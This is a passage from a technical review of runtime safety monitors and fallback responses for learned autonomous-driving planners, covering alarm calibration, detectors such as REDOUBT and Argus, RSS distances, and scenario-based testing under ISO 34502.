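This is good evidence that the alarms often come early enough to be useful. It provides little evidence about how much harm false alarms would cause, because every scenario was dangerous and braking was rarely a mistake.

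### Ignoring errors that don't affect the plan

A forecast can be badly wrong without affecting the ego vehicle. Farid and colleagues give the example of a car that is predicted to go straight but turns. The error is harmless if the car turns away from the ego vehicle's lane, but if it turns into that lane, the ego vehicle may have to brake. They call the second case a task-relevant failure and built a detector that responds only to such failures.

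The detector uses the planner's cost function, which gives higher values to worse outcomes, such as a short time to collision. At each planning cycle, the predictor samples M possible futures for each road user, and the planner computes a cost for each one. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector computes the actual cost and raises an alarm if it is higher than all or nearly all of the M predicted costs. If a car turns away, the cost falls and the detector raises no alarm, however low a probability the predictor gave the turn.

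The detector needs no training, and its threshold can be set using probability theory alone. With 59 samples, for example, it can raise an alarm only when the actual cost exceeds all of them. If the actual cost lies outside the top 5% of the predicted distribution, an alarm requires that none of the samples fell in that top 5%. The chance of this is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This guarantee applies to one road user at one moment, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of road users. The corresponding bound on missed anomalies is about 95%, which is too high to be useful. In tests with the false-alarm bound set below 5%, the detector had a miss rate of 28.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3.4%.

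Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 short stretches of nuPlan driving by hand, using only plots of the predicted and actual trajectories, and found a harmful prediction error in 3.5% of them. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.864 for a threshold on time to collision and 0.693 for a detector that flags any movement to which the predictor assigned a low probability. At its best threshold, their detector missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and raised alarms on 8.4% of the harmless stretches. Because harmful errors were rare, these rates correspond to about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones.

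On 3,890 stretches of collision-free human driving, the likelihood-based detector raised alarms in 58.5%, while the task-relevant detector raised them in 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its calibration. People often do things to which a predictor assigns low probability, but most of those actions don't affect the car.

Ranking the costs takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, because the planner has already computed them. But these tests used a conventional planner with a hand-written cost of seven weighted terms. A planner trained purely by imitation has no such cost, so engineers would have to supply one. The detector also can't raise an alarm before the other road user starts to deviate from the forecast, whereas RiskMonitor can evaluate a plan before the car carries it out.

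### Checking the plan against its explanation

Some recent end-to-end planners are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and produce a short written explanation and a trajectory. If the explanation describes a stop for a red light but the trajectory continues through the junction, at least one of them is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could use such contradictions.

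They collected 150 explanations and matching trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and labelled them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't visible in the scene, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. The explanations were least reliable for manoeuvres needed in dense traffic. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 explanations involving lane keeping, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes, 6 of 13 for finding a gap and 3 of 8 for yielding.

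Of the 100 trajectories with reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched trajectories were safe and a match didn't guarantee safety.

The automatic monitor uses a general-purpose language model without training it on failures. The model receives the planner's explanation, the trajectory as a list of numbers and a few examples, and scores from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matches the trajectory. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. When given only raw positions, the monitor confused bends in the road with manoeuvres. In one case the planner's explanation described a small move left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre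 of its lane, the car had moved left.

Adding these lane measurements helped all four language models that Yu and colleagues tried as judges. With the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and raised 4 false alarms. Without lane measurements, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. With every judge, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones, depending on the judge. Of two novelty detectors based on the reconstruction error of camera images, one flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and the other flagged none. The samples are small and come from a single planner, and the researchers had already removed unreliable explanations by hand, which isn't possible while a car is driving.

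The monitor's speed is another obstacle, since the planner produces ten plans a second. A judge that writes out its reasoning took 3.75 seconds per plan. One that returns only probabilities took about 0.1 seconds but raised the most false alarms. The monitor also receives no information about other road users, so it can only estimate from the ego vehicle's speed whether a plan to "keep distance" does so.

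### Calibrating the alarm

All these scores need a threshold, and a raw score of 0.3 from an ensemble or a head isn't a probability of anything in particular. Conformal calibration is a method for choosing the threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose engineers have scores from 199 calibration scenes and want at most 5% of similar scenes to raise an alarm. They sort the scores and set the threshold at position

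(199 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 190

so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. The reasoning is simple. A new scene makes 200 scores in total, and if the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, it exceeds the threshold only when it ranks among the top 10. The chance of that is 10/200, or 5%.

Conformal calibration is almost the same as taking the 95th percentile. With 1,000 scenes, it uses the 951st lowest score instead of the 950th. It adds a proof that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The proof doesn't make the score any better, though, since random numbers calibrated this way would also raise alarms in 5% of scenes.

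The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 199 scenes per set, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so 3% or 7% would not be unusual. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) calibrated the disagreement of an ensemble that forecasts pedestrian motion. They aimed for an error rate of 4% and report 4.4%.

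The equal ranks depend on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration scenes and the new scene wouldn't change their joint probability. Driving violates this assumption in at least two ways.

First, successive frames depend on each other. At ten frames a second, 199 frames cover 20 seconds of one drive, which might all be spent behind the same lorry. Contreras and colleagues therefore drew one random data point from each recorded pedestrian trajectory. But they trained the ensemble on the rest of each trajectory, so the threshold may be slightly too low for new pedestrians, as it is when a detector's fitting and calibration data share drives.

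Second, the vehicle's own actions change what it encounters next, so a threshold calibrated on human driving may not be valid once the planner is driving. The alarm also changes the distribution, because a car that brakes at every alarm makes the drivers behind it more impatient. Engineers can reduce the problem by calibrating on drives controlled by the planner and its monitor, using one scene from each drive. They would have to recalibrate after every significant change to the planner or the monitor.

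Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all scenes. If 80% of driving is on quiet roads with alarms in 1% of scenes, and 20% is in dense traffic with alarms in 21%, the overall rate is 5%. Calibrating separately for dense traffic would correct this, but it needs enough independent scenes of that kind. Very low alarm rates also need very large calibration sets. At 20 planning cycles a second, one false alarm per hour is one in 72,000 scenes, and the method can't set a finite threshold for that rate with fewer than 71,999 calibration scenes.

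### Confident mistakes and scarce failures

A monitor that relies on the planner's confidence fails when the planner is confidently wrong. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, found that end-to-end planners' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, and show cases in which a planner heads off the road because it is sure that the ground there is drivable. Their remedy is to estimate inherent uncertainty from the camera images. For each small patch of ground, their network estimates the probability p that the patch is drivable and computes its entropy H, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 at p = 0.5. The patch's safety score is

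S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

A patch with p = 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47, so it scores only 0.71. Each candidate trajectory gets the score of its worst patch, so one low-scoring patch can count against an otherwise good path. Ryu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other traffic doesn't react. However, the score describes the road surface and not whether another driver will yield, so it covers only part of the uncertainty in dense traffic.

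The planner may also have failed to detect the object it is about to hit. A monitor that reads the planner's tokens might then miss the object too, but the evidence is mixed. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the tokens-only version of RiskMonitor ranked near misses with undetected objects about as well as those with detected objects, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89, so the tokens seem to contain some trace of the danger. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless plans, it caught a smaller share of the near misses with undetected objects, and on UniAD it caught few of them.

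Monitors have few failures to train on. Using near misses instead of collisions as the label provides more examples, but it also counts some plans that merely pass close to a pedestrian as failures. Xiong and colleagues also divided the harmless examples into groups, combined each group with all the near misses, trained a separate monitor on each combination and averaged the results. This makes better use of the near misses without adding new ones. The test set contained only 67 to 115 dangerous episodes per planner, so the detection rates are uncertain.

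Simulation can supply more failures. In NeuroNCAP, half of the 28,025 recorded planning steps were dangerous, but they came from only 14 original scenes. With so few scenes, the stronger monitor's higher AUROC (0.872, against 0.798 for the collision rule) could have been due to chance. A shortage of failures also limits calibration. To guarantee that a monitor misses at most 5% of failures, engineers could set the threshold at the 10th smallest score among 199 failures. But these would have to be independent failures of the current planner, and each retraining would make them out of date.

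## Checking scene and decision together, and responding to an alarm

An OOD detector misses failures in familiar traffic, and a failure monitor may be unreliable in traffic unlike its own training data. A car can run both checks at once, as in REDOUBT, a system by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. REDOUBT accepts a planner's decision only if the scene is familiar and the decision looks certain. Otherwise it raises an alarm, and the car needs a response safer than the rejected plan.

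Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained four planners (PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope) on 300,000 nuPlan scenes, all from the more common half of the scenario types. They then froze each planner's weights and added two modules, one to score the scene and one to score the decision. REDOUBT adds between 3 and 11 milliseconds to a 50-millisecond planning cycle.

### Scoring the scene with flow matching

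The scene module estimates how common the encoder's vector z is among familiar scenes. A normalizing flow does this with a fixed series of reversible steps. Flow matching instead learns a velocity for every point in the vector space at every time t from 0 to 1. Points that start in a simple, known distribution and follow these velocities end up distributed like the vectors of familiar scenes.

To train the module, engineers draw a random starting point z₀ from the simple distribution and the vector z₁ of a familiar scene. They pick a random moment t and find the point on the straight line between the two:

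z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

The velocity along this line is z₁ − z₀, so training adjusts the network u to reduce

‖u(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

Many such lines pass close to any given point, and the network learns their average velocity there.

To score a new scene, the module runs the motion backwards from the scene's vector z₁ to its starting point z₀. The log density is

log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(z_t, t) dt

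As with a normalizing flow, the first term is the density of the starting point and the second corrects for stretching and squeezing.

Suppose z is a single number, the starting distribution is a standard bell curve, and familiar scenes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow then halves every number, and the integral is log 0.5 = −0.69. A scene at z₁ = 0.5 came from z₀ = 1, so its log density is −1.42 + 0.69 = −0.73. A scene at z₁ = 2 came from z₀ = 4 and has a log density of −8.92 + 0.69 = −8.23. The second scene is about 1,800 times less likely.

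REDOUBT starts from a mixture of Gaussians because familiar driving forms several clusters. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian lowered the average AUROC from 0.8205 to 0.7546, slightly below the 0.7568 from an ordinary Gaussian mixture fitted to the planners' vectors.

The module then combines the log density with the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories, after rescaling both:

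E_p = log Σ_i exp(p_i)

familiarity = λ log p₁(z₁) + (1 − λ) E_p

The definition of p_i is unclear. The paper defines it as the probability of candidate i, but also describes E_p as replacing softmax probabilities, which suggests raw logits. If the p_i are logits, E_p is the earlier energy score with its sign reversed, and it can vary widely. If they are probabilities that add up to one, E_p for three candidates lies between 1.43 and 1.55, and it measures little more than how strongly the planner favours one candidate. The scene results don't depend heavily on which definition is correct, since adding E_p raised AUROC in reactive traffic only from 0.8082 to 0.8205.

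### Scoring the decision with violation energy

Human driving logs contain very few collisions to learn from, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues create training labels from geometry. They build a map in which every point stores its signed distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, with negative values inside the forbidden area. They cover the ego vehicle with N circles of radius R and look up the distance d from the centre of each circle at each of the T steps of the trajectory. The violation energy is

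E = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i φ(d)

The penalty φ is zero when d is at least R. When a circle overlaps a forbidden area, the penalty is exp(R − d) − 1 for obstacles and R − d for the road edge.

With R = 1 metre, a circle whose centre is 0.5 metres outside a parked car gets a penalty of 0.65, and one whose centre is 1 metre inside the car gets 6.4. The same two distances at the road edge give 0.5 and 2, so the score penalises deep overlap with an obstacle much more than going equally far off the road. A trajectory with one circle overlapping a parked car by half a metre for 8 of its 80 steps has an energy of 0.065.

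The training label is whether the energy E exceeds a threshold, so a scrape and a head-on crash can get the same label. The threshold removes most of the detail that, according to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, makes the energy a finer signal than a yes-or-no violation. The network learns to predict the probability of each type of violation and the distance from the human's path.

REDOUBT also combines the predicted violation risk with E_p. The printed formula adds the two, but a high E_p means the planner is confident, so a confident planner would get a higher risk score unless the rescaling step reverses the sign.

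### Results in reactive traffic

The table gives averages over the four planners for detecting unfamiliar scenes in closed-loop tests with reactive traffic:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.6123 | 88.29% |
| Energy | 0.6526 | 79.93% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.7363 | 74.65% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.7566 | 74.35% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.7568 | 75.85% |
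| REDOUBT | 0.8205 | 61.48% |

REDOUBT is clearly the best of these detectors, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes, it also accepts 61% of unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was somewhat higher in open loop, at 0.8516.

For predicting violations, the only competitor in the closed-loop tests was the energy score:

| Violation | Energy: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 | REDOUBT: AUROC | REDOUBT: FPR95 |
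|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 0.6571 | 83.43% | 0.7574 | 57.97% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 0.6707 | 74.36% | 0.7946 | 52.78% |

For violations, FPR95 is the share of harmless decisions that set off the alarm. The energy score is an easy baseline to beat because it is not trained on violations. A fairer baseline would be a small network trained on the ego vehicle's state and planned path. In the audit of VAD, such a network did as well without the planner's internal features.

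### Four categories

The two checks together divide decisions into four categories, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues illustrate with one example each:

| | Certain decision | Uncertain decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Safe: driving straight through a junction | Unsafe: left turn in dense traffic |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | Unsafe: overconfident turn across traffic | Unsafe: leaving the drivable area at a drop-off point |

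The left turn is the most important example, because an OOD detector alone would accept it. PlanScope had trained on high-density left turns, yet its planned trajectory and its other candidates all led to a collision with surrounding vehicles. In the turn across traffic, by contrast, the planner's confidence was high even though the training data had no turns of that type, so a check on confidence alone would accept the decision.

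Requiring both checks to pass is simple, but it treats an unfamiliar scene as unsafe even if the plan keeps well away from other road users. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* proposes a monitor that computes the region each road user could plausibly reach and rejects a plan that enters any of these regions. A filter adjusts the size of the regions according to how well the predictor has recently performed. The check therefore becomes stricter when the predictor does badly in unfamiliar traffic, but such traffic does not trigger an alarm by itself.

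### What the 90.53% recall means

In reactive traffic, the full system caught 90.53% of what Wang, Zhou and colleagues call potentially unsafe scenarios. The figure needs careful reading, because they count every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, including those in which the planner committed no violation. The total has three parts:

| Category | Contribution to recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
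| Familiar scene, violation | 1.16 |
| Unfamiliar scene, no violation | 10.73 |
| Unfamiliar scene, violation | 78.64 |

Nearly all of the recall therefore comes from unfamiliar scenes. The paper doesn't report how the missed 9.47 points divide among the categories, so REDOUBT's recall for violations in familiar scenes could be anywhere from 11% (1.16 of 10.63 points), if all the misses were there, to 100%, if none were. The overall recall thus gives almost no information about failures in familiar scenes.

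An OOD detector that flagged every unfamiliar scene but missed every violation in a familiar one would still have a recall of at least 89%, because violations in familiar scenes make up at most 10.63% of the total.

The 78.64 points are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that the planners committed a violation in 88% of the unfamiliar scenes that REDOUBT caught, whereas Diffusion Planner, a comparable system, collided in about 6% of a standard set of nuPlan scenarios. "Uncertain" may therefore mean that the decision module raised an alarm, whether or not the planner committed a violation.

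The shares also don't reflect how often each kind of scene occurs on the road. The 19,685 test scenarios include up to 500 of each type, so a rare type can count as much as a common one.

The recall results also omit the false-alarm rate. Recall can't be judged without it, because a monitor that flagged everything would reach 100% recall. The separate tests suggest the rate could be high, because catching 95% of collisions in them meant flagging 58% of harmless decisions.

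Finally, the comparison with simpler methods is unclear. In the text, the results are 55.29% for uncertainty estimation alone and 65.73% for OOD detection alone. In the table, the first figure is for a Gaussian mixture, which the other experiments use only for OOD detection, and the second is for the energy score, which they use for both tasks. The labels in the text may be swapped.

REDOUBT's AUROC results are good evidence that both modules improve on the detectors they were compared with. The left-turn example shows that the second module is worth having, but the published results don't show how many such turns it would catch.

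### How many alarms a car can handle

Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar scenes and checks a new scene every 10 seconds, with each result independent of the last. It makes 360 checks an hour and, if every scene is familiar, raises an average of 0.05 × 360 = 18 false alarms, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

Adding a second check increases the number of false alarms. If the scene check and the decision check each flag 5% of harmless cases independently, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless case is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, which gives 35 false alarms an hour. A decision check that flagged 58% of harmless cases would raise 209 an hour by itself. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the two checks together could flag no more than 0.28% of harmless cases.

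Few of these alarms would be real. If the planner made one dangerous decision every 100 hours (an invented figure), the single 5% detector would raise 1,800 false alarms for each one.

Engineers can reduce the load by requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds, but this delays the response. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulation in which the car hit a pedestrian in the lane. An uncertainty monitor had raised a warning, but it did not last for the three successive updates needed to trigger a response.

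The tolerable alarm rate depends on how the car responds to each alarm. Eighteen alarms an hour are acceptable if each one only switches the car to a slightly slower trajectory, which nobody would notice, but not if each one triggers an emergency stop.

### Choosing another trajectory

The mildest response is to reject the planner's first choice and take another candidate. If "go now" fails the check, the car might wait for the next gap instead, as long as that plan passes.

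Hu and colleagues use this method when correcting VAD's plans. Their optimiser starts from eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as braking, following the original plan or moving sideways. A candidate plan passes if the car's outline stays at least 5 centimetres from every other road user's predicted outline for 3 seconds, and the car takes the best candidate that passes. Without this test, collisions on 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost the same distance.

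Checking more forecasts sends the car to its next fallback more often. Hu and colleagues check only the most probable movement of each road user. When they instead checked every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of planning steps with no acceptable candidate rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

Switching to another candidate also doesn't help when all of them are bad, as in PlanScope's left turn. When no candidate passes, Hu and colleagues' system follows the centre of the planned route at the speed the car had when the trouble began, subject to a radar-based limit. This keeps the car moving but may take it straight into the conflict that caused the alarm.

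### Handing over to a rule-based driver

A more drastic response is to switch to a different controller. In a Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller drives until a check fails, and then a simpler, better-understood one takes over.

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to three end-to-end systems, TCP, UniAD and VAD. Its monitor predicts where every vehicle will be over the next 3 seconds, using a simple model of steering and acceleration. It enlarges each vehicle's outline over time to allow for prediction errors, up to 200% for other vehicles and 130% for the ego vehicle. An overlap between outlines counts as a hazard if the predicted moment of collision is no later than it was in the previous frame. The monitor also checks for missed stop signals and for a car that has stopped where it has no reason to.

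Argus keeps a short record of recent results and takes over when the number of collision or signal hazards in that record passes a threshold. To prevent rapid switching, it returns control only after the original system produces several safe plans in a row.

The substitute driver plots a path around static obstacles and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

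s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the obstacle, Δv the closing speed, a the maximum acceleration, b the comfortable braking rate, s₀ the minimum gap and T the desired time gap. For example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, with illustrative values of v₀ = 15 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds. At 60 metres it still accelerates slightly. A later alarm leads to a harsher response, because the car brakes at 2.3 m/s² at 30 metres but at 6.7 m/s², an emergency stop, at 20 metres.

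Wang, Lu and colleagues report that Argus raised driving scores in CARLA by 150.30% on average and prevented 64.38% of violations. The percentage increase is relative to low starting scores, and a rise from 20 to 50 points, for example, would be a 150% increase. Argus's takeover decisions scored 0.899 on F₃, which weights recall much more heavily than precision. A monitor that caught 99% of hazards but took over unnecessarily half the time it intervened would get about the same score.

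A car can also blend the two drivers. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, give the rule-based planner more influence when the scene is less familiar. Both planners assess the same K candidate trajectories. The rule-based one scores each candidate on seven ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second. It converts the scores R_k into probabilities and then into imaginary observations:

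prior_k = N_prior × exp(R_k/ζ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/ζ)

The constant ζ sets how strongly the rules favour the best candidate. The learned planner adds its own count n_k, an estimate of how much training data supports candidate k in this scene. The final probability of each candidate is its share of the combined counts.

Suppose the rules give "go" 10 counts and "wait" 90. In a familiar scene, the learned planner might add 700 for "go" and 200 for "wait", so the probability of going is 710/1,000, or 71%. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add only 7 for "go" and 2 for "wait", so the probability falls to 17/109, or 16%.

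On nuPlan, RuleFuser improved safety metrics in unfamiliar scenes by an average of 38.43% over the learned planner alone, with little loss in similarity to human driving. It shifts control gradually between the learned planner and the rules, so the choice between them doesn't depend on a single threshold. But the rules have the least influence in familiar scenes, so RuleFuser would barely correct a planner that is confidently wrong in a left turn that is common in the training data. Argus would be better suited to that failure because its check doesn't depend on how familiar the scene is.

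Rule-based fallbacks can also fail because they check for the wrong problem, and intervening more often doesn't necessarily help. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studied faulty commands that were safe for the moment but made the trip fail, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. In a simple highway simulator, the faulty planner completed 44% of its missions, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety didn't improve on this. A monitor that predicted both safety and mission progress before accepting a command raised the rate to 73%, with an average of 5.4 fallbacks per run. Another safety-only method intervened about 50 times per run and completed 40% of missions.

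### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye published in 2017, tells a car when to slow down without estimating novelty or uncertainty. It defines minimum distances and a required response when the car comes closer. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

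or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min.

Suppose both cars drive at 14 m/s (50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

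d_min = 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25 = 23.1 metres

If the gap is smaller, the rear car must begin braking at b_min or harder within its response time. A car that follows the rule won't hit the car ahead as long as the assumed limits are correct. The guarantee fails if the road is too slippery to brake at b_min.

At this speed, a car covers 23 metres in 1.65 seconds, and many drivers in heavy traffic leave a gap of only about one second. An RSS car would have to fall back, and another driver may then move into the gap and make it too short again. Under the less cautious assumption that the ego vehicle can also brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 9 metres, so it depends heavily on the limits engineers choose.

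*AutoAgent0* tests RSS braking around SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end planner, on 160 simulated CARLA routes with unusual hazards. The driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. This drop is weak evidence against the braking rule itself, because the system ignored a braking request whenever the planner's own trajectory scored higher. In one run, RSS triggered a braking request for animals crossing the road, but the planner's original trajectory scored higher, and the car braked too late.

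### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping as a last resort creates a new hazard for the vehicle behind in dense traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle and a following car are both driving at 14 m/s, 10 metres apart, when the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². The other driver reacts after 1 second and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 6 metres and the following car is 8 m/s faster. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the difference in speed stays the same and they collide 0.75 seconds later at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

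If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the other driver responds at 5 m/s², the gap never falls below about 6 metres. Gentle braking is therefore much safer for the traffic behind, but the vehicle needs 33 metres to stop from this speed instead of 12, so the alarm must come early.

Where the car stops also matters. A car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks the oncoming lane, and drivers who steer around it may enter someone else's path. The stopped car may also hide pedestrians or block an ambulance, so Argus treats an unexplained standstill as a hazard that calls for a takeover.

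Simulated tests can make stopping look safer than it is. Replayed vehicles don't respond to a stopped car as real drivers would, and a metric that counts only at-fault collisions may leave out a crash in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind.

One way to avoid a bad stop is to plan a safe one beforehand. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let a car follow an intended trajectory only after verifying that it is safe. Their method accounts for all the movements that other road users could legally make. If a situation becomes critical, the car follows a prepared fail-safe trajectory to a state in which it can safely remain. Such a check could keep the car from entering the junction without room to leave it. The verification still depends on the car detecting other road users and on those users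 obeying the law.

### Recovering after a stop

A fallback that only brakes can avoid a collision but leave the car stuck, so *AutoAgent0* adds a recovery stage. A rule-based verifier first checks whether the planner's trajectories avoid collisions, stay within the road edges and make progress. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, chooses from a list of manoeuvres that includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing. The verifier then checks the new trajectory. If the trajectory fails, the model receives the reasons and chooses a different manoeuvre.

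The table gives results for SparseDriveV2 as the researchers added one part after another:

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

With braking as the fallback, the verifier prevented 79% of the collisions but slightly reduced the success rate. Recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone, because moving around a blockage exposes the car to traffic that a stationary car would not meet.

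The system is also slow. The default model took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer a request, and a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time. The system could help a car that has already stopped behind roadworks, but the faster verifier and the brakes have to respond to an imminent collision.

### Asking a human

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also suggest that an alarm could trigger a request for a human to take over. This is realistic only if somebody is ready to drive. Wang, Lu and colleagues point out that at SAE automation level 4 and above, the vehicle is responsible for the fallback. Even an attentive driver needs time to understand the scene. If that takes 5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres, so it needs an automatic response until the driver takes over.

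Remote operators have more time to respond if the car has already stopped safely, but false alarms can overwhelm them. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 raised 18 false alarms an hour, operators would receive 18,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, that would keep 150 operators constantly busy.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues propose saving flagged scenes for further training, which can be done without changing the car's behaviour. A false alarm then takes up some storage and a reviewer's time, so engineers can set a much lower threshold for saving scenes than for braking. They can also turn the saved failures into tests for the next version of the planner.

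## Scenario-based testing

A flagged scene becomes a useful test once engineers can rerun and vary it. Scenario-based testing does this for whole families of traffic situations. Engineers describe the conditions in which the car has to drive, break them down into situations with exact numerical values, run the planner through a selection of these and judge each result. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) reject the alternative, driving enough miles to show that the car is safe, as too expensive for highly automated cars.

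### From a description to a test case

Scenario-based testing starts with the operational design domain. For example, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Their tests can therefore omit left turns across traffic, while tests of a planner for city streets need to include those turns and many other scenarios.

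Menzel and colleagues describe each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at a single value. For a car that cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, the levels might look like this (the ranges are invented):

| Level | Cut-in |
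|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the ego vehicle |
| Logical | Ego speed 15–35 m/s, other car's speed 10–30 m/s, gap 5–50 m, sideways speed 0.3–1.5 m/s |
| Concrete | Ego speed 20 m/s, other car's speed 14 m/s, gap 20 m, sideways speed 1 m/s |

A logical scenario can also include probability distributions, conditions such as "the other car is slower", and correlations, for instance between lane width and curve radius. Without these, a random draw can produce situations that never occur on a road.

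Only concrete scenarios can be run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows ISO 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria.

The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that specify trajectories from those that specify only attributes, such as a speed. In a closed-loop test, fixing the other car's whole trajectory makes the test non-reactive. If the scenario fixes only the starting values, the car's later behavior depends on the traffic model, so two laboratories can run the same scenario with different traffic models and test different situations.

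### The six layers

To avoid forgetting part of the scene, many engineers work through a layered checklist. PEGASUS, a German research project, developed one for motorways, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it to cities:

| Layer | Examples | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Two lanes in each direction |
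| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | The car that cuts in |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, icy roads | Daylight, dry road |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, radio messages between vehicles | None |

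Some objects change layer. A tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies on the road.

The layers let a tester change one part of a scene and keep the rest. Scholtes and colleagues suggest that engineers can test a motion planner with only the road network, traffic guidance and dynamic objects, whereas a perception system also needs roadside structures and weather. The smaller set is reasonable for a motorway cut-in on a dry day, but it would make city tests too easy because they would leave out wet roads and pedestrians hidden by roadside structures.

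The model describes only what is physically there. It leaves out goals and norms, so the pass criteria have to come from elsewhere.

### The process in ISO 34502

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), divides scenario-based testing into a sequence of steps. Engineers first state which safety property the tests should demonstrate. They define the relevant space of scenarios, look for risk factors in it, and derive test scenarios that cover it. They then choose concrete scenarios, assign each to a test environment, run them, and evaluate the safety of the whole system.

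The standard defines a scenario as critical if it contains at least one risk factor, which is anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. A scenario is hazardous if harm occurs unless someone or something other than the driving system prevents it. For example, a cut-in on a wet road is critical for every car, but hazardous only for a planner that would crash if the other driver didn't swerve back.

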